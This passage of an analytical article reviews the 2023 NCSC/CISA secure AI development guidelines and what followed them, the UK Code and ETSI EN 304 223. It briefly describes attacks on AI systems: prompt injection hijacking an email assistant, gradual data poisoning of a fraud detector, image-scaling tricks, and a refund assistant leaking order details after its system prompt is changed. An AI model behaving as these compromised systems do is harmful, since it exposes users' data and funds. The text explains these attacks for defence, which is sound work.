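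The agencies don't say how much testing is enough, so a provider could run one of these tools briefly and call the result an evaluation. This was still a problem in 2026. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. The paper discloses that Irregular, its lead author's employer, sells red teaming and might profit from the recommendation. RAND, which employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

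Customers often don't test AI tools either. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. This makes it more important that providers run their own tests and, as the guidelines ask, are clear about known limitations and likely failures.

The last deployment recommendation is to make it easy for users to do the right thing. Providers should weigh the business benefit of each new setting against its security risk. Ideally, the most secure setting is the only option. If users need a choice, the default should be secure. Providers should also prevent malicious use, tell users which parts of security are their responsibility, and explain where their data goes, including whether employees read it or the company retrains models on it. A business that rents a model needs this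 information about data to write an honest privacy notice for its customers.

### Incidents and the price of audit logs

NCSC and CISA treat security incidents as inevitable. They ask providers to plan for different scenarios, revise the plans as research advances, train responders to deal with AI-related incidents, and keep offline backups of critical digital resources. An attacker who gets into the provider's network can't delete or encrypt a backup that isn't connected to it.

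The training matters because the right response to an AI incident may be unfamiliar. If a hidden instruction has taken over an email assistant, there may be no software patch to install, and the quickest remedy might be to stop the assistant from sending mail. If poisoned data entered a system three months ago, last night's backup contains it too, and the team needs an older copy that it knows is clean. The guidelines don't include sample plans. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared resource hub and the red-teaming specifications.

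Providers should also give customers high-quality audit logs "at no extra charge". An audit log records who did what and when. If a thief copied the shop's API key, the log might show thousands of overnight requests from an unfamiliar IP address. A customer who has to pay extra for logs may not buy them, and would then have none to check after an attack.

Storing and serving these records costs the provider money, and the guidelines don't discuss who pays. A provider would probably spread the cost across all its prices, so every customer would pay a little for something most rarely use. That is reasonable for a basic protection, but harder for a small provider than for a large cloud company. NCSC and CISA also don't define "high-quality", so a provider could cut costs by keeping a week of logs instead of a year. Readers can also easily overlook that the logs should be free. Davis Wright Tremaine's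 summary, for example, mentions maintaining high-quality audit logs but not providing them to customers at no extra charge.

### Monitoring behaviour and inputs

The operation recommendations start with monitoring. Providers should measure the system's outputs and performance so that they can spot both sudden and gradual changes that affect security. NCSC and CISA expect them to identify possible intrusions as well as natural "data drift", in which the model's inputs change as the world changes.

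Suppose a bank's fraud detector normally flags 2% of payments and the figure falls to 1%. Someone may have poisoned the detector, or there may be less fraud. The bank has to investigate a sample of payments to find out. If the bank compares each week only with the week before, an attacker who shifts the rate very slowly may never trigger an alarm, so the bank should also compare current results with a fixed record from a period it trusts.

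Providers should also monitor and log inputs, including prompts. NCSC and CISA suggest looking for adversarial inputs and for "out-of-distribution" ones, which are unlike the data the model learned from. They mention attacks that exploit data preparation steps, such as cropping and resizing images. For example, an attacker can design a large picture that turns into a different one when software shrinks it for the model. A person who checks only the original will miss the attack, so the provider should also keep or inspect the smaller version.

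Logging prompts also stores customers' personal details, so the guidelines recommend that providers monitor inputs "in line with privacy and data protection requirements", protect logs as sensitive data and document retention times. They don't specify how long to keep a prompt or whether to remove names first. Deleting prompts quickly limits the damage from a leak but removes evidence. A provider that deletes everything after a day could miss an extraction campaign that sends a few queries per account over several months. One compromise would be to delete the text early and keep the times, account numbers and query counts for longer.

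### Updates

NCSC and CISA want every product to include automated updates by default, with secure, modular procedures for distributing them. They also say that changes to data, models or prompts can change a system's behaviour, so providers should treat major updates like new versions and test them accordingly.

A sentence added to a system prompt can affect any answer, whereas in ordinary software a developer can often trace which functions a changed line affects. If the shop tells its refund assistant to "do everything you can to help unhappy customers", the assistant may start sending refund requests that it used to refuse, or reveal details of an order to someone who claims to be the buyer's husband, even though the program around it hasn't changed. New data can have similar effects. If the supplier retrains the model on recent user feedback, the model may learn from poisoned examples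 along with the useful ones, and the security tests it passed last month are then weak evidence that it is still secure. The guidelines don't define a "major" update. A cautious provider could rerun its automated security tests after every change, and bring back the red team whenever the system gets new data sources or new powers.

Automatic updates protect customers who would never install a fix themselves, but they can also suddenly replace a model that a company has spent weeks testing its prompts against. NCSC and CISA suggest preview access, so that customers can try a new model before it replaces the old one, and versioned APIs, so that they can keep requesting a specific version until they are ready to switch.

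Letting customers stay on an old version works well when the new one only improves performance. But if the old version has a serious security flaw, customers who stay on it remain exposed. The guidelines don't specify how long a provider should support old versions or when it should force customers to switch. Modular updates can reduce this problem, since a provider can fix the software around a model immediately and let customers test changes to the model before switching.

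### Sharing lessons and disclosing flaws

The final recommendation is to collect and share lessons. Providers should join information-sharing communities, keep channels open for security feedback, and fix problems quickly. The distillation campaigns have strengthened the case for sharing. If a developer spreads its queries over three AI companies and several resellers, each may see only a modest amount of odd traffic. NSA, CISA and FBI now recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it has shared intelligence from disrupted operations with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study still ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI.

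NCSC and CISA also ask providers to give security researchers consent to look for and report vulnerabilities. Without consent, a researcher who tests a live system may break its terms of service or the law. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had built themselves rather than anyone else's, and told the affected services about their results in February 2016. That approach is much harder with a commercial language model, because an outside researcher can't build a copy of it to attack.

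The guidelines ask providers to publish bulletins about vulnerabilities when necessary, with "detailed and complete common vulnerability enumeration". The phrase seems to mix up two public catalogues, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which lists flaws in particular products, and Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists general types of flaw. Either can describe a bug in the software that loads a model, and the provider can then announce which version fixes it. It is less clear what a provider should publish when a new prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguards. There may be no fixed version to announce, and publishing the prompt would help other attackers.

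## How the guidelines were received and what was built on them

Security specialists who spoke to reporters in the days after publication mostly welcomed the guidelines but doubted that they would change much. Some complained that companies could ignore them, and others that the advice was vague or already familiar. The UK government later answered part of this criticism with a more detailed code, which became a European standard.

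### Voluntary advice and "reasonable" security

Chris Hughes, chief security adviser at the software security company Endor Labs and at the time a cyber innovation fellow at CISA, argued against relying on voluntary guidance in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*. He said that security costs money and slows products down, so companies in a hurry to sell tend to skip measures that aren't required. But he also thought that compliance rules could be bureaucratic and shut out young companies, and he hoped that some suppliers would follow the guidelines to stand out from their competitors.

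Hughes supported his point by saying that "should" appeared in the document "I think 51 times". The PDF that NCSC and CISA published uses the word 14 times, only four of them in the recommendations. The recommendations usually take the form "You apply...", which is firmer than Hughes suggested. The firmer wording makes no legal difference, and his main point stands.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described how the guidelines could gain legal force indirectly. Many US state and federal laws require companies to use "reasonable" or "appropriate" security, and what those words meant for AI was still largely unsettled. Regulators might therefore use the guidelines as a baseline. If a chatbot leaked patient records because its developer had loaded an untrusted model file without scanning it, a regulator could point out that 23 agencies had recommended scanning such files. A developer that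 had followed the recommendations could cite them in its defence.

This was a prediction, and the firm gave no example of a regulator doing it. The guidelines would also be a poor standard for settling many disputes, because where they recommend "appropriate" controls, a regulator would still have to decide what was appropriate.

In a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called the guidelines the first affirmation that AI should not be just about "cool features", speed to market and lower costs. She thought it important that so many countries had endorsed the idea.

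### Vague or familiar advice

Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, liked the focus on AI security but called the text "still pretty vague in applications of practical actions", according to TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*. In Techopedia's *World's First Cybersecurity & AI Guidelines*, Gharib Gharibi, head of AI and privacy at the data company TripleBlind, worried that organisations and countries would interpret the guidelines differently without more technical detail.

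The criticism is fair, but the guidelines are vague partly because their scope is so broad. Advice that covers both a spam filter and the most advanced language models can't easily specify how many days of testing are enough. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the document "the barest of outlines" but suggested that a company could use it to write its own security playbook.

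The UK government provided more detail 14 months later, in January 2025, when it published a voluntary code based on the guidelines (the UK Code) and a separate guide to putting it into practice. That guide, the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, lists the 2023 guidelines among its references, along with later advice from CISA and Singapore. The added detail helps with Thacker's complaint more than with Gharibi's, because agencies in the other 17 countries have no duty to interpret the guidelines as the UK does.

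Hughes also told TechFinitive that the guidelines would help organisations that didn't know where to start with AI, but not those that "already have decent security". The guidelines overlap a lot with existing security practice. Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* pointed out that keeping an inventory of assets had for years been one of the CIS Critical Security Controls, a widely used list of basic defences.

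Hughes himself gave the best reply, telling Dark Reading that the agencies were not trying to "recreate the wheel". A bank that already keeps an inventory of its servers can add models and prompts to it more easily than it can set up a separate process for AI. Even a bank with good general security might not have thought to list its prompts.

NCSC and CISA want a company's suppliers to meet its own security standards, but Resilient Cyber pointed out that the volunteers who maintain a free software library are not suppliers and owe the company nothing. The UK Code puts the work on the company instead. If the company chooses a component that is poorly secured or documented, it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protections and share the documentation with end-users.

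### China's absence

SiliconANGLE noted that China was not a party to the guidelines, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration earlier the same month. Gharibi thought the absence of such an important AI country might limit how widely the guidelines applied and how well they worked.

The two documents needed different kinds of partners. The declaration was a diplomatic statement about AI risks, while the guidelines came mostly from cyber security and intelligence agencies, several of which defend their countries against Chinese state hackers. Neither the guidelines nor the NCSC's launch post explains why China is absent or says whether it was invited.

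A Chinese signature would probably have had more diplomatic than practical value. Co-sealing is not binding, so it would not have obliged Chinese developers to follow the guidelines, just as American signatures don't oblige OpenAI to. A company should check any model it downloads in the same way, wherever the model comes from.

### From the guidelines to a European standard

In May 2024 DSIT published a draft of the UK Code, which it said was based on the guidelines, and asked for comments until 9 August. It planned to finalise the code and then use it as the basis for a global standard.

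DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Support for each of the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures cover only the people and organisations that chose to reply, not AI companies in general. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory requirements immediately.

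Respondents were much less satisfied with the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered, 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, 32% said it didn't, and 23% didn't know. DSIT wrongly called the 45% "a majority" and cited this support when it decided against adding sub-provisions. It commissioned the IT company Kainos to write the implementation guide instead.

DSIT took the finished code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which issued a technical specification in April 2025. On 8 December 2025 ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can still choose whether to follow it.

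The standard is nearly a copy of the UK Code, and its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". One useful addition links the roles in the standard to those in the EU's AI Act, which is binding. For example, a developer may be a "provider" under the Act. ETSI does not claim that meeting the standard also satisfies the Act.

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard, and that ETSI was developing a conformity assessment. The assessment may turn out to be the more important of the two. With an agreed way to check a supplier's claims, customers could demand evidence instead of a promise.

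### What changed in the wording

The guidelines' 17 recommendations became 13 principles in the UK Code. Five of the principles, including "Secure your infrastructure" and "Secure your supply chain", have the same titles as recommendations in the guidelines. The Code has 72 numbered provisions under its principles, the same number that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported for ETSI's April specification.

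Of the 72 provisions in the UK Code, 49 use "shall", which DSIT defines as a requirement of the voluntary code. The others use "should", which marks a recommendation. A company that ignores a "shall" provision breaks no law, but it cannot honestly claim to follow the code. This gives customers something more definite to ask about than the guidelines do with wording such as "You understand".

DSIT also replaced the guidelines' division between providers and users. The UK Code assigns duties to developers, to "system operators" that deploy AI, and to "data custodians" that control data permissions and integrity. An organisation can have more than one role. A shop that builds a support assistant on a rented model is probably both the assistant's developer and operator, while the company that made the model is also a developer.

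Some duties became more specific, but others became weaker or disappeared:

| Subject | Guidelines (2023) | UK Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit logs | Providers give customers high-quality logs at no extra charge | Operators must log system and user actions, with no rule on price |
| Updates | Automatic by default | Developers must provide security updates "where possible" |
| Outside researchers | Providers consent to research and reports on flaws | Developers and operators must publish a disclosure policy |
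| Public training data | Providers document its sources | Developers must also document how they obtained and used it |
| End of life | Plans cover how to retire a system | Developers and operators must securely delete the relevant data and settings |

DSIT intended the code as an addendum to a separate code for software, which may be why it left out some general measures. The omission of free logs is still a loss for a customer who reads only the AI code.

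The duty to publish model hashes became firmer but narrower. Under the UK Code, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others, and ETSI kept this sentence unchanged. It makes clear who must publish the hashes but leaves out datasets, signatures and timing, which the 2023 guidelines covered.

The most serious omission is signatures, which the provision does not require. DSIT says the hashes will let others verify that components are authentic, but an attacker can replace an unsigned hash along with the file.

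Both rewrites keep one weakness of the 2023 guidelines. Developers must warn operators about threats that they "cannot" resolve, and operators must warn end-users, but there is still no test for what counts as "cannot".

### Fit with AI agents

Neither the 2023 guidelines nor ETSI's 2025 standard mentions AI agents, which are systems in which a language model plans tasks and carries them out with tools such as email or a database.

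Much of the advice still applies to AI agents. The guidelines' limits on actions matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that only answers questions, and ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions it needs on other systems. But some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task, so a list of components and permissions that was complete at launch may be out of date an hour later.

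In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tested how well 16 security frameworks cover systems of several agents. They used generative AI to list about 1,700 possible threats, had a certified specialist review the results, and organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories. They then scored each framework against every item on a three-point scale.

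OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3%, yet the paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both can be true if each item is scored from 1 to 3, as the reported averages suggest. A framework that ignored every threat would then still get 33%. OWASP's 65.3% would be an average of 1.96 points per item, just below the scale's midpoint of 2, which was also the minimum the researchers expected.

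These results are weak evidence of the guidelines' value for ordinary AI systems. The researchers instructed the AI model to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single models, so a framework got no credit for good advice on familiar problems such as malicious model files. The three frameworks that Nguyen and colleagues singled out for their coverage are all newer and more focused on agents than the guidelines. If these frameworks still have large gaps, a general document from 2023 probably has larger ones.

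The May 2026 joint guidance on agents is more specific. It divides the risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Its Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), lists six authoring agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, all of which had also signed the 2023 guidelines.

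The new advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is much stricter than the 2023 guidelines, which did not rule out any type of task. The agencies also advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, the advice excludes some of the uses companies want most, such as an assistant that reads and answers confidential email.

### Evidence of use

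There appears to be no study of how many AI providers follow the guidelines, or of whether those that do suffer fewer successful attacks. Such a study would be difficult because the recommendations overlap with older standards, and because two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company "understands" the value of its assets.

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) gives some idea of how UK businesses handled AI security in general shortly after the guidelines came out. It is based on 350 telephone interviews in January and February 2024. Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for it and 13% were unsure. The results don't represent all UK businesses, because DSIT deliberately sampled a higher proportion of medium-sized and large companies than exists in the population and did not weight the results.

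In the same survey, 39% of the businesses asked said they did not expect AI companies to build particular security features into their products, and 33% were unsure. This was discouraging for Hughes's hope that suppliers would compete on security, since customers are unlikely to choose a product for a feature they don't expect.

In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its security risks. A third of them had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Because the newer survey covered a more representative sample, and the 24% is a share of a group that includes businesses only considering AI, the figure doesn't show that security got worse after 2024.

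Only 1% of all businesses in the newer survey named the NCSC as a source of security advice. The agency may reach more of them indirectly, since 27% relied on outside consultants or IT providers, some of whom presumably read its guidance. Both surveys also provide more information about buyers of AI than about the guidelines' main audience. In 2024, businesses most often got each type of AI by buying external software or a ready-made system.

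The best evidence of the guidelines' influence is that other official documents cite them. DSIT and ETSI both do so under seven of their 13 principles. A company that follows those principles may therefore be following advice from 2023 without having read the original guidelines.

Claire W promised regular reviews in the launch post, but it is unclear whether the NCSC and CISA have carried them out. ETSI still cited the 2023 edition in December 2025, so the agencies had probably not replaced it by then, though they may have reviewed it and left it unchanged. They have since published separate advice on prompt injection and agents, which a provider that reads only the 2023 document will miss.
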